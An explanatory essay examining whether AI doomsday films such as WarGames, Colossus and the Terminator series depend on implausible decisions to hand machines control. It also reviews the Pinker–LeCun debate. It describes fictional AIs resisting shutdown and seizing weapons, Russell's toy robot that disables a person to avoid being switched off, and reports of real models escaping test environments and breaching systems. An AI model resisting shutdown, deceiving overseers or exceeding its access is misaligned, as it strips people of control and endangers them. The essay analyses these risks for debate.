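# Do AI doomsday films depend on implausible human decisions?

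## What the critics object to

In many films about artificial intelligence (AI), a computer threatens to destroy, enslave or rule over humanity. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* told this story in 1970, and *WarGames* (1983), *The Terminator* (1984) and *The Matrix* (1999) brought it to much larger audiences. The machine often does its damage with weapons or infrastructure that people let it run. A common complaint is that no sane government would connect such a computer to its missiles. Critics who make this complaint say the characters make a stupid decision only because the script needs one, and that the film leaves its audience afraid of something that will never happen.

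Critics usually object to Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, which starts a nuclear war after its operators try to switch it off. In *And then what?*, a thread on a forum for role-playing gamers, one commenter refused to believe that programmers would leave out code to stop Skynet attacking "the good guys", or that a government would build such a thing without being able to shut it down "in an eyeblink". Another replied that a military AI would rewrite its own off switch during a routine security audit, and that the human signing off the change would be an underpaid civil servant who wanted to get home at five. They disagree mostly about whether the people responsible would treat the decision as a grave choice or as routine paperwork.

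### Three claims in one complaint

The viewer's question usually bundles together three claims:

1. The film leaves out the handover, the step at which people give the machine its power.
2. The film shows the handover, but no real person would act that way.
3. The real risk from AI is therefore unrealistic.

An omission is a fault in the script that anyone can check for by watching the film. Watching the film can't show whether real governments, soldiers, companies and ordinary users would act as they do in the story. The conclusion about real risk goes further and needs its own support.

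Joshua Keating, who covers foreign policy for Vox, thinks the films leave something out. In an interview reported in Popverse's *What movies like The Terminator and Netflix's A House of Dynamite*, Keating said that they "fall a little short". They show a superintelligent AI seizing the nuclear arsenal, which Keating considers a theoretical concern for now. In Keating's view, they miss the gradual entry of AI into nuclear command and control (the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which nuclear weapons are ordered, released or held back) and the risk that the humans in charge will not understand the tools they rely on. Keating still takes the danger seriously. The full headline of Keating (2025), *When it comes to nukes and AI*, adds that people "are worried about the wrong thing".

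Not everyone agrees that these films leave out the handover of control to machines. The technology site Stuff (2026) says their dominant theme is that humans "give the machines control of the weapons of mass destruction". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a film can establish in one line of dialogue that a machine has control without showing how it got it.

*The Terminator is not a documentary*, a blog post giving ten reasons why the films are unrealistic, argues that no one would act as the film's military does. It contrasts Skynet's direct control of the missiles with launch codes kept on paper in a safe and officers who must turn keys together. The post says the military behaves as if it had "never heard of software bugs, viruses or hacking" because "the plot demanded it". Its claim that a neural network can learn only one task is plainly false of current systems, but its point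 about the missiles concerns what officers and officials would allow, so progress in AI does not refute it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* defends a more careful version of that point, arguing that the use of nuclear weapons will always ultimately depend on political and military decisions.

James Jay Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, dismisses the real-world risk as unrealistic. *AI Robopocalypse* (Carafano, 2020) discusses a planned film in which a machine intelligence sets out to exterminate humanity. Carafano judges that machines pose no greater threat to us than vampires do, and complains that the film "ducks the real issue" of whether such fiction could become fact. He argues that a machine fighting humanity would face more contingencies than it could process, but this has no bearing on whether people would hand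 it the weapons. He also ends by allowing that AI might finish us off through people "screwing up how we use AI", and recklessly handing it weapons would seem to be a clear example.

It helps to write the whole complaint out as an argument:

1. The machine in the film can do great harm only because people gave it control of weapons or infrastructure.
2. Nobody in a position to give it that control would do so.
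3. So the events of the film will not happen.
4. So AI is not a realistic threat to humanity.

Even if the first three lines are true, the fourth follows only with a further premise, that the film's route to disaster is the only one, or at least that every other route also depends on a decision nobody would make. Critics seldom state this premise, and some people who find the films absurd reject it. For example, according to The Jakarta Post (2023), Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, called the *Terminator* idea unlikely to become reality "in the coming decades if ever at all", but also warned that giving machines the power to make life-and-death decisions is an existential risk.

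The second line is also open to doubt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says an "easy way" to avoid most of the nuclear scenarios is not to give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons. This is sensible advice, but it would be pointless if nobody could ever be tempted to ignore it. It doesn't show that anyone will be tempted, only that people who study the matter don't consider the decision unthinkable.

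The objection that machines would have no motive to harm us is often confused with this one. The roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn told the news agency AFP, "Robots are not evil." Her objection is about what machines would want, while the complaint about the missiles is about what people would do, so answering one does not answer the other. A computer with no wishes could still start a war if it controlled the launch and misread a radar screen. Even a malicious computer could do little if it controlled nothing and could reach nothing.

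### What "control" means here

People on both sides use the word "control" loosely, and its meaning matters to the dispute. A *handover* happens when people give an AI system control over something important, through one decision or many small ones. A household that ticks a box to let an app pay all its bills has made a handover through one decision. A household can also make a handover gradually. It might let the app send reminders, later let it prepare the payments, and after a quiet year stop checking them, and nobody could say on which day the handover happened. Anyone who asks the question about the missiles is assuming that the handover came from a single decision.

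How much a handover matters depends on what the machine runs. A *critical system* is one whose failure or misuse could kill many people or disable a society, such as nuclear forces, power grids or payment networks. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but if card payments stop working across a country, people can't buy food or fuel.

*Formal authority* is the legal or official right to make a decision. *Functional control* belongs to whoever's judgement settles the matter in practice, with or without that right. Someone driving through an unfamiliar city with a satnav has all the formal authority, because they are licensed, at the wheel and legally liable. But if they follow every direction it gives, the satnav has functional control over the route.

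In a *human in the loop* arrangement, a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out, as when a banking app asks a customer to confirm a transfer. The customer keeps formal authority but may lose functional control, because someone can press "confirm" forty times a month without reading the screen. The same can happen in war. In an interview with BBC Science Focus, the defence analyst Paul Scharre described an idea from Chinese scholars, a "singularity on the battlefield", the point at which machines make decisions faster than people can understand them, so that humans "effectively have to turn over the keys".

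According to EFF, the computer in the films' nuclear scenarios either could launch the weapons itself or convinced people to launch them by simulating an attack. If so, the complaint that no one would connect the computer to the missiles applies only to the first case. In the second, a person still gives the order, so the computer doesn't need to be connected to the missiles.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using accounts. For example, an agent can log in to a booking site, reserve a hotel room and pay by card, rather than just suggesting a hotel as a chatbot might.

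In December 2026 the leading AI systems can work as agents, writing and running software, using online services and completing long tasks with little supervision. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that the models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" (*Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). They can also break into computers. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that during the summer OpenAI and its rival Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real systems. Taking over the world would require much more. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report as concluding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and lists what they would have to get much better at, including long-term planning,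 hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

The summer's escapes also showed that restrictions on AI models can fail, which weakens a reassurance technologists often offer. IBM's *Modern solutions could save the day in many AI disaster films* notes that film villains have "unlimited ability to execute code and access various networked resources", whereas engineers can restrict real models and fit them with remote kill switches. But a testing environment is one such restriction, and models built by two of the most capable companies in the field got past theirs.

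### Why the dispute revived in autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) attributes his decision to a worry about recursive self-improvement, an AI's hypothetical ability to keep improving its own capabilities. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that public attention surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

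Other insiders had left with warnings before Coxon, but this case differed at least partly because colleagues who had stayed agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" in a post that Fortune (2026) quotes. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and added that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

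Coxon's audience was also far larger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million. Since the argument had hardly changed, Lichtenberg looks for the cause in the public mood. Americans had turned against the data centres that AI runs on, and 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

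Some critics doubted the motives behind such warnings. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they believe Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Axios' reporters were unconvinced, having talked for months with employees who sounded "increasingly spooked". The argument continued in November, when the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks Anthropic was taking, the day before the company's stock-market launch. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks' *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026).

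Journalists covering this repeatedly referred to films. In September, Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) told public-radio listeners that killer-AI films "feel more real than ever", under the headline "The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming". In October, Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026) asked an AI specialist how realistic that scenario is.

Skynet is a poor test of what Coxon actually said. His posts spoke of systems that "can hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". In that scenario, nobody needs to connect a computer to the missiles, because it gains access on its own. Someone who finds Skynet ridiculous may therefore feel they have answered Coxon when they have only rejected a film's plot. This confusion is easy to fall into. Keating told Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that when people hear about his work on AI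 and nuclear weapons, movies "inform a lot of people's thinking on this".

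## How the machine gets its power in the best-known films

Anyone with a few free evenings can test the claim that these films leave out the handover. It helps to put the same questions to each one:

1. Does the film show the handover, report it in dialogue or leave it out?
2. What reason do the characters give?
3. Does anyone object?
4. Can people undo it?

The ten films below run from 1957 to 2025. They are mostly famous films rather than a representative sample, so they can disprove a claim about all such films but can't show what is typical. *Dr. Strangelove* is included because people give up a decision to its machine, although the machine is an automatic device and not an AI.

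### The missile crews in *WarGames*

*WarGames* (1983) treats the handover with more care than any of the others. In the opening scene, two Air Force officers in an underground launch centre receive what looks like a genuine order to fire. The missiles launch only if both men turn their keys. One refuses to kill 20 million people without speaking to somebody first, and the other draws a gun on him. The order turns out to be a drill. Reflections on Film and Television (2023), a review blog, notes that officials are alarmed afterwards because crews refused to carry out 22% of the launches.

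The officials meet at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. John McKittrick, the civilian engineer in charge of its computers, wants to take the men in the missile silos "out of the loop". He argues that a missile fired from a submarine could arrive in six minutes, which barely gives the president time to decide, and that computers should do everything after that decision. General Beringer, who commands NORAD, trusts the men and wants to keep them, but he loses the argument. The plot summary on IMDb, a film database, also puts the engineer and the general on opposite sides. IT Brew, a technology news site, mistakenly calls McKittrick a general, which obscures that a civilian proposed replacing the soldiers over a military officer's objection.

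The writers meant the objection to be taken seriously. One of them told MEL Magazine about meeting General James Hartinger, the real NORAD commander and the model for Beringer. Hartinger loved the film's message, which the writer summed up as "don't get humans out of the loop".

Viewers still disagree about what the officials hand over to the machine. According to Computational Complexity's *War Games* (2023), a post on a computer science blog, NORAD cannot trust humans to launch the missiles, so it builds an AI to replace them. A commenter under the post answers that NORAD built a system to launch the missiles "on human authority". The commenter is right about formal authority. The president still gives the order, and the computer, WOPR, needs a launch code and the highest level of military alert, DEFCON 1, before it can fire. But the crews could refuse to launch, even though no rule gave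 them that power, and more than a fifth of them did so in the drill. This gave them some functional control over whether the missiles flew, which the officials took away by replacing them.

The rest of the plot depends on that missing veto. David Lightman, a teenage hacker looking for unreleased computer games, reaches WOPR over a telephone line and starts a game of "Global Thermonuclear War". The phone line is more plausible than it sounds. Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at the RAND Corporation, had assured the writers that even a secure military computer might have remote access so that staff could work at weekends.

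In *WarGames*, NORAD's screens show a Soviet attack that the computer WOPR is simulating, and the generals prepare to retaliate. So far the computer is dangerous only because people believe the attack is real. Stephen Falken, the scientist who designed it, persuades General Beringer to wait until the first bombs should have landed, and the bases on the target list report that they are unharmed. WOPR then starts guessing the launch codes so that it can fire the missiles itself. In the opening scene, an officer could have stopped a launch by refusing to turn his key, but the launch centres are now empty.

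In *WarGames*, General Beringer demands that somebody unplug the machine, but he is told that the computers in the silos would interpret a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and launch their missiles. Computational Complexity suggests unplugging the silo computers too, "but that wouldn't have kept the movie going". A commenter points out that the film addresses this, because there are more than a thousand missiles and no time to disconnect them, and adds that the true solution was to stand down from DEFCON 1.

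The fan encyclopedia TV Tropes suggests why officials would build such a trap. Having just learned that missile crews might refuse to launch, they would also worry about a Soviet agent inside NORAD or a general who lost his nerve, and would want a point after which neither could interfere. This is a fan's inference that the film never makes explicit, but it follows the same reasoning that led officials to remove the crews.

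WOPR's operators never find a way to switch it off. It stops on its own after playing tic-tac-toe against itself and concluding that nuclear war has no winner either.

Garrett Gross, a security executive who told IT Brew that he had watched the film more than twenty times, does not object to machines acting without a person clicking "approve". But he would have written a rule beforehand forbidding the film's machine from looking for launch codes. On that view, officials might defend their decision to replace the crews, but they were wrong to set no limits on the machine that replaced them. Critics who call the film absurd tend to treat the two decisions as one.

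### Handovers that nobody can reverse

In *WarGames* the lack of an off switch is a side effect. In two older films it is deliberate.

*Dr. Strangelove* (1964) has two handovers of control, the first to a person. Plan R lets a junior commander order a nuclear strike if a surprise attack has cut off Washington. The president approved the plan after a senator complained that the American deterrent lacked credibility, and he has since forgotten about it. A deranged general uses it to send 34 bombers to the Soviet Union. To prevent an enemy from sending false orders, the bombers' radios accept only messages that begin with a three-letter code, which only the general knows.

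Then the Soviet ambassador reveals that his country has built a doomsday machine. If its computers detect an attack, they will set off a store of buried bombs, and the fallout will kill all human and animal life. The American president asks why anyone would build such a thing, as critics ask about Skynet. The ambassador explains that the arms race and the space race cost too much, and the public was grumbling for nylons and washing machines. The doomsday machine cost a small fraction of one year's defence spending. The deciding factor was a New York Times report that the Americans were working on one too, which made the Soviets fear a "doomsday gap". Some Soviet officials "fought against it" but lost. The Americans had studied the idea and rejected it.

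Nobody can disarm the machine, because it will explode if anyone tries. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, calls this essential. A threat to destroy the world deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and few people would believe that a leader would carry it out. A machine that nobody can stop removes that doubt. When the president asks whether the Soviet premier is threatening to set it off, the ambassador replies that this "is not a thing a sane man would do". The film's characters agree with the critics that no sane person would fire the weapon, and they take the decision away from people for that reason.

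In *Dr. Strangelove*, the title character points out that the Soviet doomsday machine is useless as a deterrent if the other side doesn't know about it. The Soviets were saving the announcement for a party congress on Monday. The film is a satire and plays the delay for laughs, but its argument for automatic retaliation is serious. The Soviet Union later developed a real system nicknamed the "dead hand", although *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) explains that this system left the launch to officers on duty.

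*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) stages the handover of power as a ceremony. Charles Forbin, the computer's designer, walks alone through its halls, switches it on and seals the entrance behind him. He and the president then announce to the press that Colossus now runs the country's defence. The public is told that human error and tampering are no longer possible, according to Frame Rated's *COLOSSUS*, a retrospective review. Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), a film blog, quotes the description of the machine as "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated". The seal guards against saboteurs, who might reach any switch the president could reach, but it also keeps out the machine's owners.

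This film shows the handover but no argument about it. USC's *Colossus*, an essay on a University of Southern California site, calls the president "bizarrely complacent" and says any doubts about the plan are "strangely absent". A reviewer on a University of Sydney (2022) site jokes that the "low-bid contractor" switched Colossus on without beta testing. These complaints about the characters' behavior are fair, because it would be very strange for a government to surrender its whole nuclear arsenal for good, on the first day, without one official dissenting.

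The film's second handover is easier to believe. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. The president agrees, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The computers soon invent a language no human can follow. When the two governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile at the other's country, and the governments hurry to reconnect them. According to USC, Colossus destroys Guardian at this point, but in the film the two machines merge.

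People then try twice to take back control. Programmers try to overload Colossus during routine maintenance, and it has them shot. Engineers secretly fit the missiles with dummy triggers, but Colossus has been watching them and detonates two warheads in their silos as punishment. The film ends with Colossus in charge.

### How Skynet gets the missiles

*The Terminator* (1984) comes closest to what the critics describe. Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from the future, tells Sarah Connor that the defence network's computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", and then decided to exterminate humanity. Reese was born after the war and doesn't know why anyone trusted the computers or whether anyone objected. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*, a reference article, connects the story with President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. Audiences in 1984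 may have readily believed that the military would give such work to computers, but the script leaves them to supply the reason.

In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator takes about a minute to tell Sarah how the AI Skynet will get its power. A company called Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computer systems. The Air Force fits Cyberdyne's computers to its stealth bombers, which then fly without crews and build up a perfect operational record. Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet, and the military removes human decisions from strategic defence. Skynet learns quickly and becomes self-aware. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home.

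Skynet gains power through the kind of gradual handover that Keating finds missing from such films, although the film covers it very quickly. Before anyone gives Skynet control of the missiles, unmanned bombers have flown safely for years and Congress has approved the funding. The weak point is the inference from the bombers. Flying an aircraft well on thousands of ordinary days is poor evidence that a computer will judge a nuclear alert correctly, because nobody can test it on thousands of nuclear wars.

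In the Terminator's account in Terminator 2, no one objects to handing control to Skynet. But Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, is horrified when he learns what it will do, and he helps Sarah Connor destroy his research. They can still prevent the handover because it hasn't happened yet.

*Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) shows the military handing power to Skynet on screen, in response to an emergency rather than a good record. A computer virus is spreading through civilian networks and starting to knock out military ones. The Pentagon wants to connect Skynet to everything so that it can hunt down the virus. Robert Brewster, the general in charge of Skynet, thinks it isn't ready and would rather keep humans in the loop. As more systems fail, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presses Brewster and asks whether he will be in control of Skynet. Brewster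 says yes and connects it. The virus turns out to be Skynet, which has already spread to computers all over the world. There is no central machine to destroy, and Skynet launches the missiles.

In the third *Terminator* film, officers hand over the missiles because they fear a virus, so the jibe in *The Terminator is not a documentary* about officers who have never heard of viruses doesn't fit that film.

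In *Terminator 2*, a long record of good service explains how officials could fail to see any danger. *Terminator 3* uses an emergency to explain how Brewster could activate Skynet despite seeing the danger. He has the formal authority to refuse, but Skynet has shaped his choice by causing the emergency and then offering to fix it.

### HAL, the Entity and an older supercomputer

*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) doesn't show people handing control to the machine. When the spaceship Discovery appears, its computer, HAL, is already running it. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), a critic's history of AI villains, describes HAL as responsible for every part of a months-long flight. The film does give a reason for trusting HAL, which boasts that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. When HAL wrongly predicts that a component will fail, the astronauts Dave Bowman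 and Frank Poole discuss disconnecting it. Bowman concedes that these computers have a "perfect operational record", the same phrase the Terminator uses about the bombers 23 years later, but Poole thinks it sounds like famous last words.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reads Bowman and Poole's lips, kills Poole and three sleeping crew members, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL by hand. Few people would call the decision to give HAL control implausible, because a spaceship needs a computer to keep the crew alive and the only lives at stake are those on board. The film doesn't show that decision being made, but this does the story no harm because the audience can guess what happened.

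In *The Invisible Boy* (1957), by contrast, the computer tries to take power that nobody gave it. A research institute uses it for calculations. It hypnotises a scientist's ten-year-old son, gains control of a robot through him, and puts implants in adults to make them obey. It plans to rule the world with a weapons satellite. Its designers have kept back the last piece of control, as the critics say any sensible person would. The computer needs a code to become fully independent, and only the boy's father knows it. To get the code, the computer orders the robot to torture the boy, but the robot refuses and later wrecks the computer's power supply.

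The villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is the Entity, an AI with no body or single location. It began as an American cyberweapon. Late in the first film, an intelligence chief admits that the United States planted an early version on a Russian submarine to sabotage it. The program escaped and spread through the world's networks. In the second film, it takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another, and the American president's advisers urge her to strike the other nuclear powers before the Entity can use their missiles.

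In these films, people release the Entity, a program that can break into enemy systems, and then try to own it once it gets loose. No government decides to give it its weapons, so there is no such decision to explain. Ethan Hunt, the hero, is almost alone in wanting to destroy it. He and his team eventually trap it using source code from the sunken submarine.

According to Michigan Public, late twentieth-century films expressed a worry about ceding control to technology, while films of this century express a worry about losing it. The Entity fits the later pattern. *The Invisible Boy* is an exception, since its computer was already seizing power in 1957, and *Terminator 3* fits both patterns.

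### The films compared

| Film | Handover | Reason given | Who objects | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | None; the computer seizes control | None | The scientist whose code it needs | Yes, with a robot's help |
| *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) | Reported | Low cost; fear of falling behind | Some Soviet officials | No, by design |
| *2001* (1968) | Absent; HAL already runs the ship | A perfect record | Two astronauts, after HAL makes an error | Yes, after four deaths |
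| *Colossus* (1970) | Shown | No human error, no tampering | Nobody beforehand | No, by design |
| *WarGames* (1983) | Shown | Crews refuse orders; too little time | NORAD's commander | No; the computer stops itself |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Reported in a line | None | Nobody | Only by winning a long war |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Reported in steps | A perfect record, then a funding bill | Nobody in the Terminator's account | Operators fail; the heroes prevent it |
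| *Terminator 3* (2003) | Shown | An emergency | The general who then goes ahead | No |
| *Mission: Impossible* (2023, 2025) | None; the Entity seizes control | None | Hunt, who wants it destroyed | Yes, with its source code |

The complaint that these films leave out the handover of power is wrong as a generalization. *Colossus*, *WarGames* and *Terminator 3* show the handover, and *Dr. Strangelove* and *Terminator 2* report it with reasons that a viewer can weigh. The complaint is true of *The Terminator*. It is also true of *2001*, but the omission does no harm there. In the other three films the machine takes control for itself, so they don't support the argument that an AI could do harm only if people gave it the weapons.

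Critics have a stronger case in the last column, because the least believable part of many of these films is that people hand over power without keeping any way to take it back. *Dr. Strangelove* gives a serious argument for doing this, and *Colossus* gives a weak one. In *WarGames*, the officials seem not to have thought about how to take power back until the general asks to have the machine unplugged.

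Films also tend to end with the machine's defeat, although the evidence on how often is poor. Boyd's *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom* sorts films by their endings and finds that people usually stop the machine. One passage mentions 61 films, but the introduction and the table give 157, of which 81 end with the threat averted, 56 contain no such catastrophe and 20 end in "full doom". Boyd puts full doom at roughly one film in nine, but the table makes it about one in eight. The article gives no rule for choosing the films, and a borderline ending could be classified either way. Boyd counts the first *Terminator* as a threat averted, "sort of", with the nuclear war still to come. The tally covers only endings, so it can't show how often films skip the handover.

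### Why films hurry through this step

The Terminator's account of Skynet takes up about a minute of a film that lasts more than two hours. The full story would include years of contracts, test flights and budget hearings in which nothing goes wrong. Those years would give Skynet a good record, but they would be very dull to watch. Michigan Public similarly said that the harms AI was already doing in 2023, such as making social media dangerous, were not "terribly cinematic".

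A thriller also needs a villain, and early enough for the heroes to fight it. If fifty officials each make a small, defensible decision, none of them is much of a villain, and the machine has no role until the last decision is made. Boyd says that films "like villains with faces", and that *The Terminator* turns a worldwide catastrophe into a single figure who can walk through a door. A working off switch would remove that villain and end the film, so the writers have to get rid of it, usually with only a line or two to explain why it isn't there.

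In the 1966 novel that *Colossus* adapts, Forbin voices doubts to a president who is eager to be rid of the burden. The 100-minute film leaves out these doubts, and lack of time doesn't fully excuse the omission. *WarGames* is only 14 minutes longer, and it includes a disagreement by having a general object in one meeting.

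## The argument that nobody would hand over control

Showing a handover on screen doesn't make it believable. A viewer can watch General Brewster connect Skynet in *Terminator 3* and still insist that no real general would do it. Some well-known scientists have made much the same argument about AI in general:

1. An AI can cause a catastrophe only if people give it control of critical systems.
2. Giving it that control would take decisions that competent people do not make.
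3. So such a catastrophe is unrealistic.

### What Pinker and LeCun argue

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In a 2018 newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he argued that people who fear an AI will destroy us as a side effect of some goal we give it have to make two assumptions. The first is that humans are clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but "so idiotic" that they would put it in charge of everything before testing it. The second is that the machine could work out how to rewire brains but would misunderstand a simple request.

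The following year, Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* called such scenarios "self-refuting". His examples include an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam, and another that turns all matter, including us, into paper clips. His answer to the threat of a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer is "Don't build one." He also asserts the first premise, saying that an AI without human cooperation would remain an "impotent brain in a vat".

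Most of that essay explains why Pinker expects people to be sensible. He argues that norms, laws and institutions determine what a society does with a technology, and that prophets of doom ignore them. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum warned Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Yet rich democracies have not put a camera in every bar and bedroom, though they have long been able to. Pinker also points out that death rates from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the rules and designs. He finds it absurd that engineers from such a society would suddenly give untested machines total control of the physical world.

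Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues from engineering practice. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes in full a half-joking Facebook post in which he wrote that a takeover "Terminator style" would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes". He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the BBC that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it" (republished by 21st Century Chronicle). He said nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because turbojets didn't exist yet, but engineers later made them very reliable. This is a fair point, but it covers only dangers that the builders notice in time.

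In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous". Robbins (2026) writes in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, that Pinker also dismisses numerical odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". Robbins adds that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

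In November 2026, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* attacked *AI 2027* itself. In one of *AI 2027*'s endings, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", meaning people think they have made its goals match their own. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then exterminates humanity with biological weapons. Whatever its other faults, this story doesn't depend on the idiots Pinker described in his 2018 essay. The people in it trust the AI because it has served them well, much as the officials in *Terminator 2* trusted Skynet's makers.

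Pinker's account of what AI can do is out of date. In 2019 he wrote that AI systems could handle only problems that needed no stepwise or abstract reasoning, and he called each one an "idiot savant". According to Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker guessed in 2022 that larger models would still fail at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two, and in 2023 he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI agents now also enter computer systems without authorisation. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. Korman nevertheless thinks the real danger from AI is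 mundane, and that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" makes it worse.

These mistakes make the argument about the handover harder to rely on, though they don't refute it, because it concerns what people would do. Nobody in 2019 had much reason to put an idiot savant in charge of anything important. An organisation has far more reason to give control to a machine that does skilled work well and cheaply.

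### Why the objection from motive is separate

Pinker and LeCun also argue that an AI would have no wish to dominate us. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue that intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and does not supply the goal. Intelligence went together with a drive for dominance in our ancestors because they were competitive primates. AI never went through natural selection, so it has no such drive unless somebody puts one in.

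Like the roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn's remark that robots are not evil, this does not address what people would do. LeCun and Zador write that AI "can (and almost certainly will) be weaponized", and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Their prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody would give a computer weapons.

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and other researchers argued with him in the comments. The *LessWrong* post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains the exchange. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, replied with a toy model in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

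Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, without any hatred or desire for power.

LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the robot's objective. In the toy model, they could subtract a penalty *c* for disabling a person. Pressing the button would then be worth 1 − *c*, and the robot would not press it if *c* was larger than *p*. LeCun thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to omit such a term, and asked why anyone would build a car without brakes.

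LeCun first argued that machines lack a dangerous motive, but he ended by relying on the competence of their designers. Russell's model also has a gap. It shows how a harmless goal can lead to harm once a machine has the means, but not whether anyone would give a coffee robot a button that disables people.

### Most people, or everyone who could do it?

The second premise may well be true of most competent people. But if one reckless organisation is enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion follows only if every organisation able to cause one holds back, year after year.

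In the Facebook exchange, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked how anyone could guarantee "that no single human will act stupidly" and unleash a dangerous AI. He thought greed for power was a likelier cause than stupidity. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Americans sensibly decide not to build a doomsday machine, but their decision does not protect them because the Soviets have built one.

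Pinker's evidence mostly concerns how well-run societies behave. He argues that norms matter more than technology partly by pointing out that democracies at the technological frontier protect free speech, while many poorer strongman states jail their critics. But if norms are what restrain governments, a government with bad norms is less restrained. In his 2018 essay he took comfort from the fact that the world had survived "half-mad despots with nuclear weapons, namely Stalin and Mao". But Stalin and Mao are also examples of dangerous people who controlled dangerous systems.

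The word "competent" can hide this difficulty. If it describes only people who would never give an untested AI control of a power grid, the second premise is true by definition. But the argument then also needs the premise that only competent people run power grids.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the number of organisations. Suppose that *n* organisations could each hand over a critical system, and that each has a probability *p* of doing so in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so within *t* years is

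1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

If 20 organisations each have a 1% chance per year of handing over control, the chance that all of them hold back for ten years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. So the chance that at least one hands over control is about 87%. These inputs are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

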